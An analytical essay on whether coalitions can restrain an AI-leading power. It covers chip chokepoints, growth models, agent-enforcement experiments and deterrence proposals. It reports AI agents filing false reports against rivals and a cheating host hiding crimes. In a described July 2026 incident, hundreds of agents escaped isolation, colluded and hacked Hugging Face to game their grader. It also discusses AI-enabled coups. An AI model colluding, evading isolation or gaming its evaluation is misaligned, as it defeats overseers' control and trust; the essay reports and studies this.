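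China can't easily make up the difference itself. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

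This chokepoint may therefore last longer than China's hold on rare earths, which other countries can weaken by building their own refineries. But using the chokepoint gives China a strong reason to fund its own chip industry. Most countries have no AI chokepoint of their own. Chatham House reports that many developing countries would rather secure access to American or Chinese technology than make their own rules for it. They therefore have the same reason to make separate deals as they did when the United States raised its tariffs.

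### Two leaders, one discovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had both reached a dangerous capability. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The newer American cryptographic standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

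The change since the summer was rapid. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described AI-assisted attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a shortened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. The new findings concern cryptography that people already depend on.

If only one company had made the discovery, it would have had a secret that nobody else could check or counter. Two companies made it separately within months, so it is reasonable to expect that others will too. Both companies expect this, and point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. It is less clear how long others would need, because Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret. The two are also an imperfect example of rivals who check each other, because both are American and reported to the same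 government, which knew of the weaknesses while most other governments presumably did not.

The response was quick. The US government called for a faster move to the new standards on 2 December, and eight large technology companies backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own transitions forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Cooperation was easy because every company wanted its own systems to be safe and none had to punish a powerful offender. Their cooperation is much weaker evidence that they would join an embargo that made them lose customers.

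### Growth against lag

Whether a coalition can stop a leader depends on both the current size of the power gap and how it changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader has 30 percent of all power and doubles its power every year, while its rivals together have 70 percent and increase theirs by 50 percent a year.

| Years from now | Leader | All rivals together | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
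| 0 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 1 | 60 | 105 | 36% |
| 2 | 120 | 158 | 43% |
| 3 | 240 | 236 | 50% |
| 5 | 960 | 532 | 64% |

The leader outweighs all its rivals combined after about three years. If rivals with 20 of the 70 units stay neutral, it outweighs the others in less than two years. The coalitions against revolutionary France and Napoleon took more than twenty years to succeed, and a trade dispute that took four years at the WTO would end after the leader had overtaken all its rivals combined. The rivals would have to act while the leader still looked weaker than all of them together, when each has the best excuse to wait.

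In a second illustration, the rivals follow the same path as the leader but arrive later. If power doubles every year and a rival is four months behind, the rival always has 79 percent as much power as the leader, because four months is always a third of a doubling. Two such rivals together can outweigh the leader, both this year and in ten years. If growth speeds up while the lag remains four months, the percentage falls.

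| Time for power to double | A rival four months behind has | Equal rivals needed to outweigh the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 79% | 2 |
| 4 months | 50% | 3 |
| 2 months | 25% | 5 |
| 1 month | 6% | 17 |

The evidence on models is closer to the second illustration, since open-weight models have lagged by a few months for a long time. Mozilla measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. The length of tasks the best proprietary models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can. For open-weight models, task length has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so this gap has been closing. The gap in chips is much larger, and a follower who can copy a model still has to buy or build the chips. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader may also move further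 down the second table, so that a lead of a few months matters much more.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a leader in AI could dominate through economic growth alone. Economies now grow at roughly constant rates, so a country twice as large as another tends to stay twice as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising.

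In Davidson's simplest model, there is no trade or copying and an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts at Y₀, its size after t years is

Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k sets the speed. Suppose the leader produces 60 and everyone else, acting as one economy, produces 40, and k is 0.001, so that they start by growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. After ten years the leader has 150 and the others have 67. After sixteen years it has 1,500 and they have 111, so its share has risen from 60 to 93 percent. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period before growth runs into physical limits. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

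The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded with each other, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Davidson thinks the United States might exceed half alone, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would make up about 70 percent of the total.

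No country makes everything it needs, and making chips alone depends on specialised firms in several countries. Cutting off trade would therefore be very expensive for a time. Davidson replies that a leader might accept a short-term loss for lasting dominance, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate better terms. He assumes that the leader's partners would be slow to use their own chokepoints, which the rare earths dispute gives reason to doubt.

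Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle. The leader has to invent new technologies, while others can take apart its products or train their own AI on its AI's answers. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so other countries would build many of the new robots for their own use. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid profitable sales, which would take unusual control over its own economy. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with such an effort. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its chip controls. The November rule is a step in that direction, although its stated purpose is national security.

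Copying protects the followers only if it keeps pace with invention. If the leader's AI improved a technology every month and engineers elsewhere needed a year to understand each version, they would always be copying something obsolete. Strong AI of their own would help them copy faster, so the lag between AI models also matters for the rest of the economy.

The members of a winning bloc also have to fear each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. For this reason, no two of the three armed parties in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model joined against the third. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and that a single country would not have the problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

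A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. Davidson imagines a company that gains a monopoly on the best AI and buys $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If these could build copies of themselves every month, the company would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. If doubling took a year, as Davidson first estimated for the period just after AI can do all human work, the same growth would take nine years, and competitors would catch up long before then. Davidson later found faster doubling more plausible, because the AI would have improved further by the time the race began, but still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world. The company would also have to keep its own government from intervening, and the Pentagon case suggests that governments intervene over much less.

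All these calculations leave out war. Other countries might attack before the leader pulled away, and a much poorer country with nuclear weapons might still be impossible to dominate afterwards.

### Whether rulers still need followers

Every strong party in the historical cases needed people to fight and work for it, and those people could sometimes refuse, as Icelandic farmers did. AI could remove this limit. Davidson suggests that a small group that staged a coup could gain unprecedented control over a country if obedient AI ran the government and much of the economy. Obedient AI would also solve the aggressor's problem in Hausken's model, where his own men prefer to stay home and let others take the risks.

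*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how such a group might get that far. A head of state could insist that military AI obey no one else, or developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people adopt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower change that nobody has to plan. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed the citizens' labour and taxes. A state that drew its income from AI would have less reason to look after them, and their strikes would put little pressure on it.

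However, AI does not yet reliably follow orders. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Parrack, and a ruler could hardly stage a coup with AI that attacked the wrong target. This obstacle will shrink as AI gets better at following orders. Rulers will also need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories until robots can do that work.

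The power to refuse a government's demands may also pass from soldiers to AI suppliers. Anthropic tried to stop its AI from being used for surveillance and autonomous killing, and the government treated that influence as a danger. A government that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have no supplier that could refuse.

Weak parties can also use AI in place of followers. A small country, for example, may soon be able to run thousands of skilled AI workers to defend its networks. Chatham House expects cheaper AI tools to help smaller states and armed groups catch up with the traditional powers. Chips limit how much this helps, because stronger actors have more of them and can run more copies of the same model.

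### Acting before others can respond

Coalitions need time to agree on who did wrong and who will pay for the punishment, but AI agents can act in hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. An alliance of governments would have reacted much more slowly than the company that ran the agents.

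AI might also help coalition members share evidence, draft terms and watch each other for free-riding. But the delays in the historical cases came mostly from conflicting interests. Prussia stayed out of the war of 1805 because it wanted to see who would win, and faster messages would not have changed that. AI would speed up a coalition most if its members had already agreed on what would trigger a response.

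Some violations are easier to detect than they used to be. Cottier and Bye worked from commercial satellite images and public documents, and one image was sharp enough to show that cooling fans were turning. A country could hardly hide a data center the size of Colossus 2. But the same images can't show which model is running inside or what it has been told to do, and even chip counts are uncertain, as the wide estimate for Horinger shows. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could have learned of the weaknesses in cryptography from satellite images. Without spies or inspectors, other countries learn of such discoveries only if companies choose to disclose them.

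### Attack and defence

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies expected AI to make advanced attacks cheaper and available to more people, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the targets. They also said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. A defender who finds a flaw first can remove it for everyone, but only if the owners of the affected systems install the repair, which a large company can do much faster than a small hospital.

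Cryptography has been an unusually good defence for the weak because it costs almost nothing to use and, like the walls in Levine and Modica's model, lets a small party hold off a much larger one. If AI broke it in general, the strongest actors could read everyone else's secrets. The December findings stop well short of that because replacements already exist. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted after the July results, thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already changing its standards and could test the new ones first, provided that AI does not break all the hard problems on which cryptography relies. Anyone who learns of the weaknesses still has an advantage over those who have not yet switched to the new standards.

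Attackers have also had reason to fear damage to themselves. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack on Ukraine, which investigators attributed to Russian proxies, spread around the world, did an estimated $10 billion of damage and hit Russian-linked systems too. Chatham House expects this fear to restrain attackers less if countries stop relying on each other's technology. Chip controls and the drive for national AI systems would both reduce that reliance.

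The strongest AI powers remain vulnerable to physical attack because their power depends on a small number of large data centers. Early in 2026, Iran attacked American cloud companies' data centers in Gulf Arab countries, even though it could not have matched those companies' AI.

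## Experiments on rule enforcement among AI agents, 2024 to 2026

People and companies increasingly act through AI agents, programs that use a language model to pursue a goal with little supervision. One owner's agent often deals with another's, and neither owner can command both. Since 2024 researchers have put groups of agents into games and simulated towns to see which of them keep the rules, give up resources to enforce them or exploit the enforcement. In most of these experiments the agents are equally strong, so the results are better evidence of how enforcement works among equals than of how it works against a powerful offender.

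### Whether agents pay to punish

Early results came from games that economists had first run with people. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven copies of the same model 20 tokens each in every one of 15 rounds. Each agent chose how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. With all seven in one group, a token in the fund returned about 0.23 to the agent that gave it, so an agent would earn the most by keeping its tokens while the others gave. In every round, agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

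Some models cooperated about as much as people. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people, and nearly always chose the group with sanctions. But o1-mini, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem before answering, gave 5.4 tokens and chose that group only 28 percent of the time. One of its explanations was that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

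People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. The models' preference for rewards may have been sensible, since a reward moves a token from one member to another, but when one member punishes another, the two lose four tokens in total. Small rewards would not, however, restrain a member that gains more by cheating than the others can pay it to behave. The results are poor evidence about current models, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and two of the results for reasoning models rest on a single run.

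Small models can punish the wrong agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, and agents that contributed more received more punishment. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next, so this was not revenge. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) let agents that shared a resource choose whom to punish and vote on a common rule. In preliminary runs, most populations still collapsed within about 50 rounds. Some populations of agents with altruistic instructions harvested too little and starved.

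### False reports against rivals

Agents can also report offenders and leave the punishment to a platform. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three competitive games of 15 rounds each. In the first, agents advertised products to win votes from simulated users. In the second, they competed in pairs to write the chatbot answer that users preferred. In the third, they fished in a lake whose stock could collapse. The agents had to follow rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards.

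Half the agents in each game were bad. Some ran on a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games. Others had instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to deliberately misusing reports.

In the simplest version, any report removed its target for the rest of the game. The badly trained agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the advertising and chatbot games they also filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, the same agents reported mostly real offenders, probably because a rival that overfished also reduced their own catch. Agents with instructions to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports emptied most of the lake's boats within three rounds. (Qin's rumour about the general from Wei was a similar weapon.)

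A platform can have a second model check each report, but a liar then loses nothing by trying again. It can also remove anyone whose report fails the check, but that punishes honest mistakes as severely as lies. Ye and Steinhardt's preferred solution gives each agent a reputation,

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is its number of confirmed reports, f is its number of false ones, and k sets the penalty for false reports. Suppose k is 3. A newcomer starts at 0.67 and rises to 0.75 after one confirmed report. One false report would instead reduce its reputation to 0.33, a second to 0.17 and a third to 0.10. The platform checks an accused agent only when the reputations of its accusers add up to at least 0.67. One newcomer is enough to trigger a check, but it takes two accusers who have each made one false report.

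The penalty grows with each false report so that liars can't restore their reputations with occasional true ones. An agent with ten true and ten false reports has a reputation of 0.07, compared with 0.52 if every report counted equally.

The table shows how well each method removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| Treatment of reports | Advertising: badly trained | Advertising: told to misuse reports | Chatbots: badly trained | Chatbots: told to misuse reports | Fishing: badly trained | Fishing: told to misuse reports |
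|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the target at once | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| Reputation, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| Reputation, growing penalty | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

At its best, reputation scoring removed good agents half as often as the simplest version did, while catching the same share of bad ones. With the growing penalty, it ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and type of bad agent. It came third in the remaining one, the advertising game against agents told to win at all costs, where it did only slightly worse than checking every report.

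The reputation score's clearest weakness was against agents with explicit orders to misuse reports. In the chatbot game it scored 1.83 against them, while removing false reporters scored 6.83. A bad reputation only makes the platform ignore a liar's reports, so the liar stays in the game until others report it for something else. But removing false reporters did worse than chance against badly trained chatbots, because good agents also filed some mistaken reports and the checking model made errors. A platform that does not know which kind of bad agent it faces is therefore safer with the reputation score.

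These results are useful for understanding evidence, but the punishment was centralized. Agents supplied the reports, and a platform decided on removals and carried them out. None of the agents could resist the platform, so the farmer's problem, that nobody could make his neighbour obey a verdict, did not arise. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might attack the checking model, a possibility they did not test.

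Reputation also works only if an agent cannot easily change its identity. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a developer can copy a punished agent, alter it by 1 percent and deploy it under another name. An agent with a reputation of 0.10 would then start again at 0.67. A platform could attach the reputation to the owner instead, but Idowu and colleagues warn that this may unfairly penalise companies for behaviour they did not program.

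### An offender that sanctions did not stop

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied punishment in a simulated town of ten agents that could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. They ran four studies with 79 main runs and registered their hypotheses in advance. All three work at CoordX and helped design the system they were testing, a shared record of signed actions that every party can check. They disclose this interest and have published their code and every run.

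Every agent used a version of Grok, xAI's model. The researchers chose it as a hard case because all ten Grok agents had died within four days in an earlier simulation, which the researchers rebuilt for their own studies.

A signed record alone had no clear effect on crime. When the software also refused every attempt to use the four crime tools, no crimes occurred, as one would expect. The third study made a more informative comparison, between two ways of proving a crime afterward. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere in town, and they reported about a third of all crimes. The record proved 92 percent of these reports, while witnesses alone proved 42 percent. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it.

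Most of the remaining crime came from a single agent, Anchor, which was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict". It committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with the record and 28 without it, so better proof may have restrained them. With the record, agents were also told that a reported crime would always be proven, which might account for some of the difference.

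Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that sanctions may not change an agent's behaviour unless they also change its instructions. A simpler explanation, based on their own figures, is that agents could expect to gain more influence from crime than they lost. Intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. If victims report a third of crimes and the record proves every report, the expected penalty is about 70 points. If proof depends on witnesses instead, it is about 34. Even with certain proof, victims would have to report at least 38 percent of crimes for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Anchor's instructions would probably have made it hard to deter with any penalty, but this experiment could not show that.

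Penalties can work on AI that learns from them. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. This collusion fell towards zero as the researchers raised the penalty for pricing above the market average. Those programs updated their strategies after each penalty, whereas Anchor kept the same model and instructions throughout.

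Reporting was also dangerous. In the third study, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. People confront powerful offenders less often because they fear retaliation, but the agents kept reporting.

### When the host cheats

The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisation C, which consisted of Anchor and three other agents, ran the platform in half of the 20 runs. It decided which actions to allow, kept the only log and judged every complaint. When it did this honestly, no crimes occurred.

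The researchers then programmed the host to allow crimes by its own agents, delete them from the log, and regularly file false reports against agents of the other two organisations. Over five runs it let through 71 crimes, all by Anchor, and rejected all 42 complaints about them. It upheld all 55 of its false reports, and each led to a sanction against an innocent agent. More than half of Anchor's crimes were against agents of its own organisation, whose complaints the host also rejected. Al-Shabaab is in the same position as the host when it judges claims for the deaths of its own fighters.

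In the other runs, the three organisations kept a shared record and each checked the others' actions. An organisation's action took effect only if both other organisations approved it, and an organisation had no say in complaints against its own agents. Organisation C tried the same cheats in five of these runs. None of its agents' attempted crimes succeeded, and none of its 55 false reports stood.

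The researchers had designed the rules to produce this outcome and treated it as a check that the experiment was working. The result shows that the design works as intended under these conditions, but the agents had no way to attack the protocol. The test also left out cheating by veto. If every other organisation must approve an action, any one of them can paralyse the rest by refusing, much as one WTO member blocked the appointment of judges. Organisation C never tried this because the researchers had it apply the rules honestly to the others.

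A shared record can also block only the actions that have to pass through it. An agent in the simulated town could throw a punch only if the software accepted the command, but the farmer's neighbour could drive off the cattle without any software's approval.

The victims, who were the agents of the two honest organisations, filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to stop complaining once complaints proved useless, or to strike back. The victims attempted no more crimes against Organisation C's agents than they had under an honest host. They could have proposed removing one of those agents from the town, but nobody did, and they never organised against the host.

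This is weak evidence that AI agents can't form a balancing coalition. The runs lasted only two game days and used one model. The agents' instructions also included the statement that a reported crime "is proven from the record", which was false when the host cheated. Agents that trusted those instructions had good reason to keep filing complaints and little reason to suspect the judge.

### When one agent is stronger

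Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent an advantage within the game rather than control of the platform. Four copies of the same model shared a fund of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each could take up to $30 a round, and whatever remained then doubled, up to $120. The fund therefore lasted if they took no more than $60 a round between them. In one version, a "boss" had the same limit as the others but chose last, after seeing what they had taken. In another, a "king" also chose last but could take everything that was left.

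Across eleven models, unequal power reduced how often the fund survived all 12 rounds by up to 87 percent. GPT-5 kept the fund going in all five runs among equals and all five with a boss, but in none with a king. With o3, a reasoning model, the boss's advantage of moving last was enough to do damage, and the fund survived only two of five runs.

Most of these kings also harmed themselves. An agent's payoff each round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left in the fund. Suppose the other three take $15 each. A king that takes the remaining $75 earns 25 and ends the game. If it takes only $15, it earns 20 a round, or 240 over 12 rounds. The collapses are evidence of poor judgment as well as of the danger of unequal power. A shrewder king might take $42 a round while the others took $6 each. The fund would survive, which Borah would count as a success, but the king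 would earn 29 a round and the others only 17 each.

The weaker agents could not punish the king, talk to each other or form a coalition, so the experiment shows what a strong agent may do when nobody can stop it.

A stronger model can also give one side an advantage. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment summarised by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Claude agents bought and sold real goods on behalf of 69 employees. People with stronger models got better deals, and those with weaker ones did not notice, so they had no reason to report it.

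| Experiment | Who had more power | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Nobody | The agents, at their own expense |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Nobody among the agents | The platform, after agents' reports |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues, studies 1–3 | Nobody among the agents | The simulation, after agents' reports |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues, study 4 | The organisation that ran the platform | The host, or organisations not accused |
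| Borah | The boss or king | Nobody |

None of these experiments included an agent that the others could defeat together but not individually. The farmer's fifteen households and Qin's rivals both faced such an opponent. Each experiment in the table also used the same model for all the agents in a group, so none shows whether weak models would join forces against a strong one.

### A coalition that nobody ordered

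The best evidence that AI agents can form large coalitions comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks and meant to isolate them from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack, which nobody had ordered. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done.

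The coalition formed quickly. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began and had used it for at least four hours soon took part. By contrast, Hanseatic towns needed a general assembly to agree on an embargo, and some still refused to join.

Some agents also assigned tasks to others, and the group developed conventions for pausing or vetoing an action. When one agent was mistaken for another, they began to sign messages cryptographically. These conventions did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

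Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, a kind of sacrifice that free-riding usually prevents. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left, because they had less to lose, and sometimes pressured them heavily.

The coalition's purpose, however, was to get around rules. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and were looking for a way to fool the program they believed would grade them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

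AI agents can therefore organise far faster than the governments and merchants in the historical cases, at least when they have the same goal. These agents ran on the same or similar models, faced the same obstacle and would all benefit from getting around it. Agents that belong to rival companies or states would have more reason not to cooperate, especially if punishing an offender meant losing their owner's best customer.

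## Proposals for restraining AI-backed actors without a world authority, 2025 to 2026

If the United States or China were about to build an AI that could overpower everyone else, other countries would have no higher authority to appeal to. Researchers, executives and officials have proposed several ways to restrain such an actor without a world government. To work, a proposal needs someone willing and able to punish the strongest party in time. It also has to keep the punishers from becoming a cartel, as Cowen feared a network of protection agencies would.

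### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states will restrain one another through sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect a state to wreck a rival's project rather than let it be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The state could begin by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally bomb them. If every state expects this, none gains by racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI powers.

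The threat of sabotage suits weaker states, because disabling a data center is much easier than building one. It also requires no coalition, since one successful saboteur is enough, but each rival would still prefer that another risk retaliation.

Whether the threat deters a leader depends on how likely rivals are to notice its project and stop it. Suppose the leader gains 100 if the project succeeds and loses 50 if rivals stop it. If rivals have a 60 percent chance of noticing the project in time and a 50 percent chance of stopping it once they notice, the project succeeds 70 percent of the time. The leader can expect to gain 55, so it goes ahead. If both chances are 90 percent, the leader can expect to lose 21.5 and does better to hold back.

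Critics doubt that the chances are so high. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence, since a breakthrough may come from better methods rather than a visible new data center. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that attackers would struggle to destroy a dispersed or well-protected project. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks rivals would act too late if they waited until AI was improving itself. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information.

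That reply is partly right, but sabotage mostly just delays the leader. If a leader is nine months ahead and each attack sets it back three months, its rivals have to succeed three times just to catch up. The leader can also strike first to protect its lead, since a state with the best hacking AI could sabotage its rivals more easily than they could sabotage it. And two powers able to wreck each other's projects might agree to wreck any third country's, much as Poland's neighbours kept the peace among themselves by dividing up Poland.

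### Agreements that states can check

A state that could verify what its rivals were training would have less reason to bomb them on suspicion. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each advanced chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The chip's owner would log every training run, and inspectors would check that the saved records could have come from the declared runs. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

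Inspectors could catch a large violation by examining relatively few chips. If a forbidden run uses 5 percent of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip from the run. If the run uses 0.1 percent, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. The method depends heavily on tracking because unregistered chips can't appear in any sample.

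*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes using chip tracking and similar checks to limit the size of training runs. A coalition led by the United States and China would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. The two countries could punish a small country by cutting off its supply of chips. If one of them cheated, only the other could do much about it, and it would have to rely on trade measures or sabotage, as it would without the agreement. The agreement would mainly give it better evidence and an earlier warning.

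Shavit's method tries to keep models' weights confidential, which China would insist on, but both sides would have to trust the chips and the computers that did the checking. Chatham House warns that enforcement becomes impossible when governments keep disputing whether anyone has broken the rules. Hadfield and Weingast's households had this problem when they could not agree whether the neighbour was a thief. Chatham House also warns that lasting rules for AI may come only after a crisis. A crisis might settle a dispute over whether rules were broken, but by then the leading actor could be too strong to punish.

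The amount of time available is in dispute. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) presents the position of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think the United States probably can't make AI safe by slowing down alone. They propose that it pause research at once, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

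Governments have so far agreed on much less. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Britain's prime minister has called for international agreement on four guardrails, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. A hotline could help states see what their rivals are doing, but none of these measures gives anyone the means to punish violations.

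### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders have begun to inspect AI from inside a company that builds it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, desks and equipment in its offices and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can examine this unpublished evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, but it also decides what falls into them.

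METR's next report tested that arrangement, because it concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which competitors would like to know. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Redaction on this scale is avoidable. When METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year, it reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

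A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused in a letter on 4 December, but gave METR's main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December but naming no penalty for refusing.

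OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise.

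Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit for which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request to see more. Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may well include its most capable ones. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

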